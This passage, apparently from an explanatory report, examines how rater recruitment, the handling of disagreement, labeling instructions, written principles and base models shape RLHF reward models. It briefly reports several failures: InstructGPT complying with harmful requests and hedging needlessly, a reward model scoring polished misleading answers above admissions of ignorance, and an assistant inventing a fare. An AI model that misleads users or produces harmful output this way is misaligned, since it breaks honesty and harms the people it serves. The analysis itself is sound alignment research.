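| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's ratings 18% lower | Women's model 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' ratings 27% higher | Liberals' model 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' ratings 44% higher | White participants' model 0.046 higher |

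The models differ by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. These differences are statistically significant but look much smaller than the differences between the raters. However, the two columns use different units. The rater percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, which normally estimates the odds of a higher rating, so "18% lower" probably does not mean that men's average rating was 18% lower.

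The groups that saw less emotional awareness in the answers produced the more emotionally aware models, which may seem odd. One likely explanation is that these groups applied a stricter standard. If raters accept most answers as emotionally aware, training on their ratings changes a model little.

The study also used one judge, GPT-4o-mini, for all the models. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they measure a single idea of emotional awareness. Conservatives might have disagreed that the model trained on their ratings was less emotionally aware. To find out, the researchers would have had to have new members of each group rate that group's model.

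Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of handling disagreement among the same raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time. Training on every individual rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Averaging the ratings for each answer lowered it by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority's is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

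Unanimous ratings may have performed poorly partly because so few answers qualified, which left little data. The amount of data explains less of the shortfall for majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. An average shifts toward the minority's ratings, while a majority vote ignores them.

The rating scale mattered less than how disagreement was handled. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242 and a two-point scale by 0.198. The 0.044 difference is about the same size as the differences between the groups. A developer that recruits a balanced pool and then takes majority votes on a two-point scale could lose much of the benefit of recruiting that pool.

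### A panel chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative pool of raters produces a model that the public would prefer. They used a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose ordinary people by lottery to form a group that resembles the population. Their algorithm assigns odds to all the panels that meet the demographic targets, so that the person least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible.

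One version of the training used only the comparisons from a single panel of 145 people. Another kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each one by their chance of selection. It minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i}{k}\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in J_i} \ell_j(\theta)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of being on the panel, $k$ is the panel's size, $J_i$ is the set of comparisons that rater $i$ made, $N_i$ is the number of them, and $\ell_j$ is the DPO loss on comparison $j$. The fraction $\pi_i/k$ is the rater's share of the total weight. In ordinary training a rater's share is proportional to $N_i$. Here the part in parentheses averages each person's comparisons, and doing more work brings no extra influence.

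The researchers trained Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They judged the trained models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They used GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, to write 40 questions for each principle and rank the models' answers. For the largest Llama model, GPT-5.2 ranked the version trained on the single panel's data above the version trained on all the data without weights 61.8% of the time. It ranked the weighted version above the unweighted one 52.0% of the time.

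The contrast between these two figures is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average of the single-panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If the single panel succeeded mainly because of better representation, the weighted version should have gained about as much.

Other differences between the versions may explain the larger figure. The researchers drew only one panel, so the result may be luck. They also trained every version for the same number of steps, although the panel supplied 5,737 comparisons and the full pool 57,750. As a result, the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, and the others only twice. When the researchers shortened the panel model's training so that it changed about as much as the others, the order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly, so repetition is probably not the whole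 explanation.

The panel was also less American than the targets suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members based in the United States. Its model nevertheless beat one trained on feedback from 230 raters in PRISM's representative American sample, winning 57.6% of the time on principles that Americans had written. Something other than a close match with the American public must have contributed. Equal weighting of each person may have helped, because only the lottery-based versions used it.

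The 52.0% result is the better estimate of the effect of reweighting an existing pool. Its confidence interval runs from 50.6% to 53.4%, so the improvement is probably real but small. The result still combines the effect of the demographic weights with the effect of weighting each person equally, and it relies on an AI judge whose training also involved choices about whose preferences to follow.

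### Different people prefer different models

Larger studies have compared people's opinions of finished models without training new ones. They can show that groups want different things, but not how much a model would change if it were trained on one group's feedback instead of another's.

In the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on where the raters lived and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among Africans. An open model called Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in conversations on any topic the participant chose, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

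Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew a random sample of participants, picked the model that the sample rated highest, and measured how well it suited other people. Samples of 10, 20 or 50 were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a model that the wider population liked less. InstructGPT's pool and the core of Anthropic's both had between 10 and 50 raters. Each of these raters judged far more answers than a PRISM participant did, but collecting more judgments from the same person only averages out their occasional mistakes, and their tastes still affect the result.

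Samples from a single group tended to make worse choices for people outside it. An average over the whole population can hide this effect. In the American data, 100 White participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative 100 did, but they chose worse for people who were not White. No choice would have pleased everyone, since participants picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

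The largest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), introduced an evaluation called HUMAINE. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talked with two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. The study covered 28 models and recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters.

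Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 or older. Participants chose their own topics, so some of this gap may come from what younger and older people ask about rather than how they judge the same answer.

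Ali and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants rated answers they had not chosen. Age had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness, but people aged 51 to 60 rated the answers 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. Hardly anyone that age judged helpfulness for the 2022 assistants. None of Anthropic's select workers who answered its survey was 55 or older, and only one of the 19 InstructGPT contractors was.

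Older people can also lose influence after recruitment. In HUMAINE, participants aged 55 or older declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. OpenAI discarded ties when it trained InstructGPT's reward model, and Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. If HUMAINE's rates applied, discarding ties would cut the older group's weight by about 3% relative to the younger group's, a small loss that wouldn't show up in the demographics of the people hired.

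All of this evidence on group differences comes from people recruited through Prolific. Ali and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, and Petrova and colleagues each recruited there, and Sana and colleagues reused Kirk's participants. These samples therefore exclude people who never sign up for paid online studies, whose preferences could differ from the participants' by more than the sampled groups differ from each other.

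### Poor predictors of a person can still change a pool

Some people object that demographic groups are the wrong thing to measure, because someone's sex, race or politics is a weak predictor of how they will judge a particular answer. The data from Ali and colleagues support this, since people in the same group often disagreed about the toxicity of the same text. Agreement within each group was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants.

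The objection is correct about individuals, but a reward model learns from averages. Suppose members of one group prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time, and members of another prefer it 45% of the time. Guessing a rater's choice from their group would be right only 55% of the time. But if the starting model chooses A and B equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, an ideal policy trained only on the first group would choose A 88% of the time, and one trained only on the second would choose it 12% of the time.

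If the groups instead prefer A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the gap is still 0.1, but both policies choose A more than 99.9% of the time. The same gap can decide the outcome or have no visible effect, depending on how close the pool is to an even split.

This may help explain why Ali and colleagues found such small differences between their trained models. They averaged results over many prompts, and the two groups may have leaned the same way on most of them. An average difference of 4 points could mean a slight shift in every answer or a large shift in a few. The averages do not show which occurred, though the difference would matter a great deal to someone who asked one of the affected questions.

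The objection is stronger against demographic quotas. If members of a group disagree this much, five of them cannot represent all its views, and a panel that matches the census may still leave out a widely held opinion. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Recruiting more people helps, because a larger sample includes more of the variety within each group. A developer concerned about a particular dispute could also ask applicants for their views on it and recruit from both sides.

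### Which questions depend on the pool

People from very different backgrounds agree about much of what they want from an AI model. Before the PRISM participants talked with any models, Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. The average scores for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, and fairly few people gave low scores. The average for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, with answers spread across the whole scale.

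Most of the prompts in InstructGPT's training concerned the first kind of quality. By the contractors' count, about 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for an opinion and about 1% for a moral judgment. Nearly half asked the model to write something. OpenAI's tests suggest that replacing the contractors with similar people would have made little difference for most of these prompts. The change could have mattered much more for the few prompts about morals and politics without noticeably affecting the overall results.

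Disagreements about safety may be just as hard to see in everyday use. When HUMAINE's participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, but only 10% did when they chose an overall winner. People have little reason to disagree about ethics in an ordinary chat about recipes or job applications. Ali and colleagues found clear differences between groups, but they had chosen prompts about gender and a model that would answer them badly.

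Who is in the pool therefore matters least when one answer is plainly more accurate or better at following the instruction. It matters more for style and helpfulness, where age seems to make a difference, and probably most for moral and political questions on which the pool is almost evenly divided. The measured effects of changing the pool are modest so far, at 3 to 5 points between groups and a 52% win rate from reweighting. But these are averages, and the experiments used fairly small models and raters from a single platform.

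A developer could find the sensitive questions by asking several people to judge the same answers and recording who they are. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor rank the four to nine answers to each prompt for most of InstructGPT's data. One ranking of nine answers produces 36 comparisons, all of which reflect that person's view, so the data don't show whether another contractor would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of raters from that group should perhaps get more weight.

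## How labeling instructions set the standard

Recruitment sets each group's share of the judgments, while labeling instructions change the other part of the weighted sum, the probability $p_g$ that members of a group prefer answer A. Someone who enjoys a funny answer may choose a duller one if the developer asks for accuracy. When every group follows the same instruction closely, their choices become more alike, and the makeup of the pool matters less.

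### What OpenAI and Anthropic told their raters

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American sport. A truthful answer to the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise instead of saying the matter is unclear.

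Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark answers as "potentially harmful", but raters had to guess too much about how people would use the text. So they switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

Raters also need to know which criterion to put first when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Given a refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request, a rater following these instructions would have preferred the full answer in training and the refusal in evaluation. The finished model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of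 the same size.

Anthropic defined less, mostly letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, according to Bai and colleagues. But it gave raters a page of worked examples for the helpfulness task. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the assistant quotes $317. The assistant had no way to look up fares, so Anthropic called this a terrible response and added, "Never reward such behavior!" In another, a user asks how to introduce a dog to a cat, and the assistant passes on advice it says came from its son Cody. Anthropic told raters that an assistant may show empathy but shouldn't claim to have a life of its own.

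Nearly any rater who noticed the invented fare would object to it. Raters might not all object to the invented son, because some users might enjoy a chatbot with a made-up family. Once Anthropic had given this example, a rater who liked such answers could not reward them without breaking the instructions.

Both companies also corrected raters as they worked. OpenAI's researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's discussed such cases with the select workers on Slack. In one message, Anthropic suggested asking the model nonsense questions, such as why machine screws belong in pasta, so that it would learn to contradict the user.

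A developer can also enforce a standard by excluding people who diverge from it, as OpenAI's screening test did.

Labeling instructions can have side effects. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about what the model does not know, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging because of the instruction, but they did not train a second model without it to test this.

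Raters may also fail to follow an instruction. Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should distrust web links, yet they often preferred answers with broken links. Checking takes time, and the researchers hadn't expected raters to do much of it. When the researchers tested the reward model on examples of honest and dishonest answers, in each of its three most confident mistakes it scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Those examples came from a separate test set and may have differed from the answers raters compared.

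### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect labels. In prescriptive labeling, people apply a rule someone else wrote, while in descriptive labeling they give their own views. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone who collects labels should choose between the two. Data collected without a clear choice is neither a reliable record of people's opinions nor labeled consistently by any single standard.

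They illustrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
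| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people to apply criteria made no difference unless the criteria were detailed. People given only a short definition agreed with each other about as little as people who reported their own feelings, and the posts that divided one group were not systematically different from those that divided the other. The people given the short definition probably filled its gaps with their own opinions. The high agreement in the group with detailed guidelines means that its members applied the same standard, but someone who disagreed with the guidelines could still think that most of their labels were wrong.

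The weighted sum can include this effect. Suppose raters apply the developer's rule in a fraction $s$ of their judgments and follow their own opinions in the rest. If the rule favors A with probability $q$, and members of group $g$ would otherwise prefer A with probability $o_g$, the pool's preference is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = s\,q + (1-s)\sum_g w_g\, o_g$$

Stricter labeling rules give the raters' opinions less influence over the result and the rule author's opinions more. In the earlier example, the raters' own opinions gave A a probability of 0.62 in a 70–30 pool and 0.50 in an evenly divided one. Suppose the developer's rule always favors B, and raters apply it 80% of the time and otherwise follow their own opinions. The probability of A falls to 0.124 in the first pool and 0.10 in the second, so changing the pool moves the result by 2.4 percentage points instead of 12. Rewriting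 the rule so that it always favors A moves the result by 80 points in either pool.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions fell somewhere between a short definition and detailed guidelines. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. If two people choosing between answers would agree half the time by chance, these rates correspond to kappa values of about 0.45 and 0.26. The difference is consistent with OpenAI's more prescriptive approach, but the companies also used different tasks and recruited raters differently.

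OpenAI's screening test may not explain the agreement. The second set of contractors, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time. If they worked from similar instructions, the instructions may have contributed more to the agreement than the screening did. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of contractors may have judged different material.

### Judging facts and judging violations

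A small change in the question can change the labels even when the rule stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

Some participants looked at a picture or comment and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then counted any item with a prohibited feature as a violation. Other participants read the code and said whether the item violated it. For each code, 20 people judged each of 2,000 items in each condition.

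People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that constitute one, although both methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, it was significant for 63%.

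Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Giving participants more context, such as telling them the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove it. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference. Neither did asking for the verdict before the features instead of after them. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could harm someone. Because some changes in wording affect labels far more than others, a developer may have to test a question to find out how much its wording matters.

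Models trained on the factual answers also predicted too many violations. Training on these answers reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training on direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

These models were classifiers, and a reward model trained on comparisons might not change as much. But developers face the same choice in safety training. Suppose a developer has raters record whether an answer mentions a drug dose, then penalizes every answer that does. That model may be stricter than one trained by raters who judged whether each answer broke a policy on medical advice. OpenAI made a similar change when it stopped asking raters whether outputs were "potentially harmful" and asked narrower questions about content, although it used those questions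 to evaluate InstructGPT and trained the reward model on rankings.

### Extending a judgment, informing it or making it

When a rater and a developer disagree, the developer needs to know what role the rater was meant to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have the authority to decide how the model should behave.

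Suppose a rater calls an answer harmful and the designers disagree. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule the rater. If it is to provide evidence, the designers should consider whether the rater has noticed something they missed. If the raters have authority, the designers have a reason to follow the verdict even if it does not persuade them. Coyne argues that the choice of role should affect the rest of the process.

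| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As information to keep |
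| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an extension of the designers' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions, so they say that "we are aligning to our preferences." They also list influences they controlled less, including the raters and the customers whose prompts they used. The instructions did not make the raters' role entirely clear. Coyne points out that a contractor told to ensure that answers are harmless might apply company policy, community standards or a personal idea of harm.

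Coyne argues that the raters for Anthropic's 2022 assistant mainly provided evidence. The researchers let the raters interpret the main terms, chose them for the quality of their conversations and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne considers the Slack discussions of hard cases a minor inconsistency, because they mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters'.

The worked examples suggest that the raters' role varied by topic. The example with the invented fare helped raters recognize a falsehood, so it could improve the evidence they provided. By ruling out an assistant that claims to have a son, Anthropic had raters apply its own view of how an assistant should present itself. Anthropic left raters freer to decide which of two harmful answers was worse.

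### Whether a screened panel can have authority

Neither company claimed that its raters had authority over the model. Coyne argues that it would be "flatly inconsistent" to give raters authority while selecting them for agreement with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they disagree. Authority requires independence, which each of these practices reduces.

The two-group example supports this argument. Suppose equal numbers of people from each group apply to become raters, and a test based on the designers' opinions passes 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. This produces the 70–30 pool from the earlier example, and the policy trained on that pool almost always chose A. Without the test, the policy would have chosen A and B equally often. The designers effectively decided the question through their test, without telling anyone to choose A.

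Coyne's account of authority still allows some screening. The designers can set up the process and choose which values raters will judge, then stay at arm's length, as a government does with an independent agency. Coyne also says that a rater's view of harmfulness must be reasonable, and someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. A verdict is still the jury's if the court excludes jurors who cannot be impartial and the judge explains the law to the rest, but not if the court replaces jurors because they were about to acquit.

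Designers therefore contradict themselves if they give raters authority over a question and also screen them for agreement on it. They can consistently screen for something else, such as whether a rater reads both answers. For example, a panel could have authority over how a model discusses abortion even if the developer had excluded people who clicked at random.

A single screening test may measure both a rater's attention and their opinions, as OpenAI's test on sensitive text probably did. A developer could check by asking the people who failed to judge some of the disputed answers. If they chose differently from the people who passed, the developer would be partly deciding the question through recruitment, whereas similar choices would mean that the test had little effect on the panel's judgment of that question.

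Coyne proposes using separate processes for different kinds of judgment. Developers could choose a model's tone themselves, ask knowledgeable people about medication doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative panel decide how the model handles political controversies. This would make it clearer who is responsible for each decision. A company that called its raters public representatives but kept correcting their answers could appear to share the blame for decisions it still made itself.

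### What the rules leave open

Even a detailed list of principles leaves room for judgment, because principles conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room discretion and compare it to a judge's. For example, a patient who describes vague symptoms might get an accurate answer that causes alarm or a soothing one that leaves something out. Raters who accept both accuracy and reassurance as principles can still disagree about which answer is better. Similarly, OpenAI's evaluation instructions let raters favor a "much more helpful" answer that was "only slightly less truthful / harmless", but raters had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant.

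Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in two public datasets of safety comparisons, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness data. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair better satisfied each principle, with "no preference" as an option. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, GPT-4o either picked the same answer for every principle on which it made a choice, or answered "no preference" for all of them.

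Buyl and colleagues then looked at the pairs where the principles agreed. In Anthropic's data, human raters had gone against the principles in 28.9% of these cases. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they had done so in 14.4% of cases for overall preferences. The researchers call such choices arbitrary, which may be too strong, because nobody had asked Anthropic's raters to apply these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers. The percentages measure how often raters departed from one possible standard, as GPT-4o applied it.

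When principles conflicted, the raters of Anthropic's data tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty over being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech, though no principle always won. Anthropic had not written this ranking down anywhere. It emerged from thousands of individual choices, and the reward models partly learned it. The one trained from Llama-3 8B reversed the raters' order for 14% of the pairs of principles, and the one trained from Mistral-7B did so for 21%.

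The policies trained with these reward models did much worse. Their rankings reversed 71% of the pairs for Llama and 44% for Mistral, about the same as before this training. The raters' priorities may therefore reach the reward model without reaching the policy. But Buyl and colleagues tested the policies by asking them to choose between two answers, which they had not been trained to do. Even when the principles agreed with each other, the Llama policy went against them about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so its results may partly reflect a problem with the test.

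### Written principles for AI graders

When an AI model compares answers in place of a person, a set of written principles serves as the labeling instructions. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A language model revises answers and compares them according to the principles, and the comparisons train the policy in the usual way.

In an older account that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explained that the model used one principle at a time and that each principle came up many times during training. When principles conflict, the result therefore depends on how many favor each answer. If seven of ten principles favor answer A, three favor B, and each is equally likely to come up, A wins 70% of the comparisons. Adding four principles that favor B reduces this to 50%. This is the same weighted sum as before, with principles in place of groups of people. A developer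 who adds several similar principles about harm gives harm more weight, perhaps without intending to.

Later documents address conflicts more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes its structure as a chain of command with five levels, which a model can use to decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning and states which values should generally come first.

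When OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said that it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document when creating RLHF data. OpenAI had based parts of the text on documents already in use for that purpose. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

A written document still leaves the grader discretion, because the grader has to interpret it. In Coyne's account of Constitutional AI, the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, while the AI model draws on its training data to decide what words such as "harmful" mean. Models can interpret the same principles differently. Buyl and colleagues compared how three commercial models ranked the 21 principles with the human ranking from Anthropic's data. GPT-4o reversed the human order for 35% of the pairs of principles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 37% and DeepSeek-V3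 for 53%. Switching graders may therefore change the standard even if the document stays the same.

### Who revises the standard

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major update in February 2025, citing external feedback and the company's own research. The update put more emphasis on customization, transparency and the freedom to discuss ideas. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, an online catalog entry, quotes the October 2025 version, in which OpenAI promised continuous updates based on feedback and lessons from serving users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, calls the document the company's formal framework for model behavior.

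According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later revision on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. It also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance for older models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects such announcements, lists another revision on October 29 that gave clearer guidance on subjects including five core values, human intent, oversight, memory and personalization.

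The section on false premises addresses an old problem. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT offered several theories when asked why people should eat socks after meditating. Anthropic's raters were testing for the same weakness with questions about screws in pasta. Developers change their standards as they learn from their models' mistakes.

Even so, the Model Spec is a fixed anchor in the sense used here. If every rater reversed their choices, the text would stay the same until OpenAI edited it. Feedback can inform its edits, but OpenAI chooses which feedback to act on and how. The document is in the public domain, so anyone can copy and rewrite it, but only OpenAI can change the version it uses. The standard would be more responsive if OpenAI had committed to revising a rule whenever, for example, most members of a panel rejected it.

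Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines let people see and challenge the opinion that labelers apply. Publishing the guidelines lets outsiders do this too, for example by comparing two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and objecting to a change. Few outsiders could have objected when OpenAI changed the order of labelers' priorities between training and evaluating InstructGPT, because they learned of it only from the finished paper.

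AI graders also let a revision take effect faster. When a developer rewrites the instructions for human raters, the old comparisons still reflect the old rule, and a reward model trained on both old and new comparisons will mix the two standards. Anthropic's 2022 project produced about 162,000 comparisons. By Lambert's estimates, repeating them would cost at least $162,000 with human raters and less than $1,620 with an AI model. A developer that uses AI graders can therefore afford to apply a new rule to all its old data, without asking the original raters whether they agree with it.

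## What the reward model inherits from its base model

When an AI model grades answers, its own training affects how it interprets the instructions. Prior training also matters when people do the grading, because their judgments are used to train a reward model that starts as a copy of a language model. Before training on any comparisons, that copy has already learned from text which words tend to appear near "good" and which near "bad". Two developers could therefore use the same judgments from the same raters and get different reward models because they started from different base models.

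### Three models that can stay the same

A developer that runs many rounds may keep three different models unchanged, and it is easy to confuse their effects.

Each retraining of the reward model starts from the base model's parameters. Ziegler and colleagues went back to the same pretrained network every time, and so did Wolf and colleagues. Training on comparisons changes these parameters, so the base model's influence can fade as data accumulates.

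A developer may also reuse a reward model in later rounds without retraining it, much as Dong and colleagues did with the model they used in place of raters. New human judgments then don't affect its scores until the developer retrains it.

The reference model in the KL penalty acts on the policy and leaves the scores alone, so new comparisons do not weaken its influence.

One model family often fills more than one of these roles. Suppose a base model leans toward answers about independence. A reward model built on it may score those answers too high, and a policy that starts from it and uses it as the reference model already gives them more often. These two effects multiply in the formula for the ideal policy. Xiao and colleagues' alternative penalty would correct only the reference model's effect, because the policy would still follow any leaning the reward model inherited.

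### "Love" and "freedom"

The clearest evidence of inheritance began with an experiment in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Some of the reward models started from Meta's Llama family of open models, and the others from Google's Gemma family.

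Two of the reward models came from the same developer, who had trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

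Across all ten models, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Much of this variation was also explained by the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. When Christian and colleagues included both factors in one regression, the base model still improved the prediction, but its coefficient was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position.

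In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more systematically. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers a person's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers had ten leading reward models rank these words as replies to 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst.

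When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A model that simply gave high scores to words like "freedom" in any context would have ranked them higher for both questions.

The effect sizes were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed two bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap a great deal, and a random draw from the higher one would beat a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

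The difference was easier to see among the top-scoring replies, which influence the policy most. In a search of the models' shared vocabulary, the ten replies that a Gemma-based model scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. Both families rewarded words about love and friendship, but only the Llama-based models also put words like "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top.

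A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. For the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the question about the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed.

However, comparing these ten models does not isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. The developers of the ten models also used different training methods. To show that the base model caused the difference, Christian and colleagues needed to examine the base models themselves and train reward models under identical conditions.

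### The same leaning before any reward training

The reward models started from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions. A leaning in those versions might reflect the companies' own raters and labeling instructions. In that case, anyone who built a reward model on Llama would be adding new judgments to those Meta had collected earlier.

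Christian and colleagues therefore measured how likely the chat versions of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, were to reply with each agency and communion word. They then repeated the measurement on the versions that had only been pretrained. The difference appeared in both, so it began before instruction training, although that training could have strengthened it.

They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

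$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect their ranking. The logarithm causes a practical problem, because it can be huge for a nonsense word that both models almost never produce. The researchers' solution was to weight each word by its average probability under the two models:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

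Here $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama 0.5, its score is 0.48. If the probabilities are instead one in a trillion and one in a billion, their ratio is much larger but the score is practically zero.

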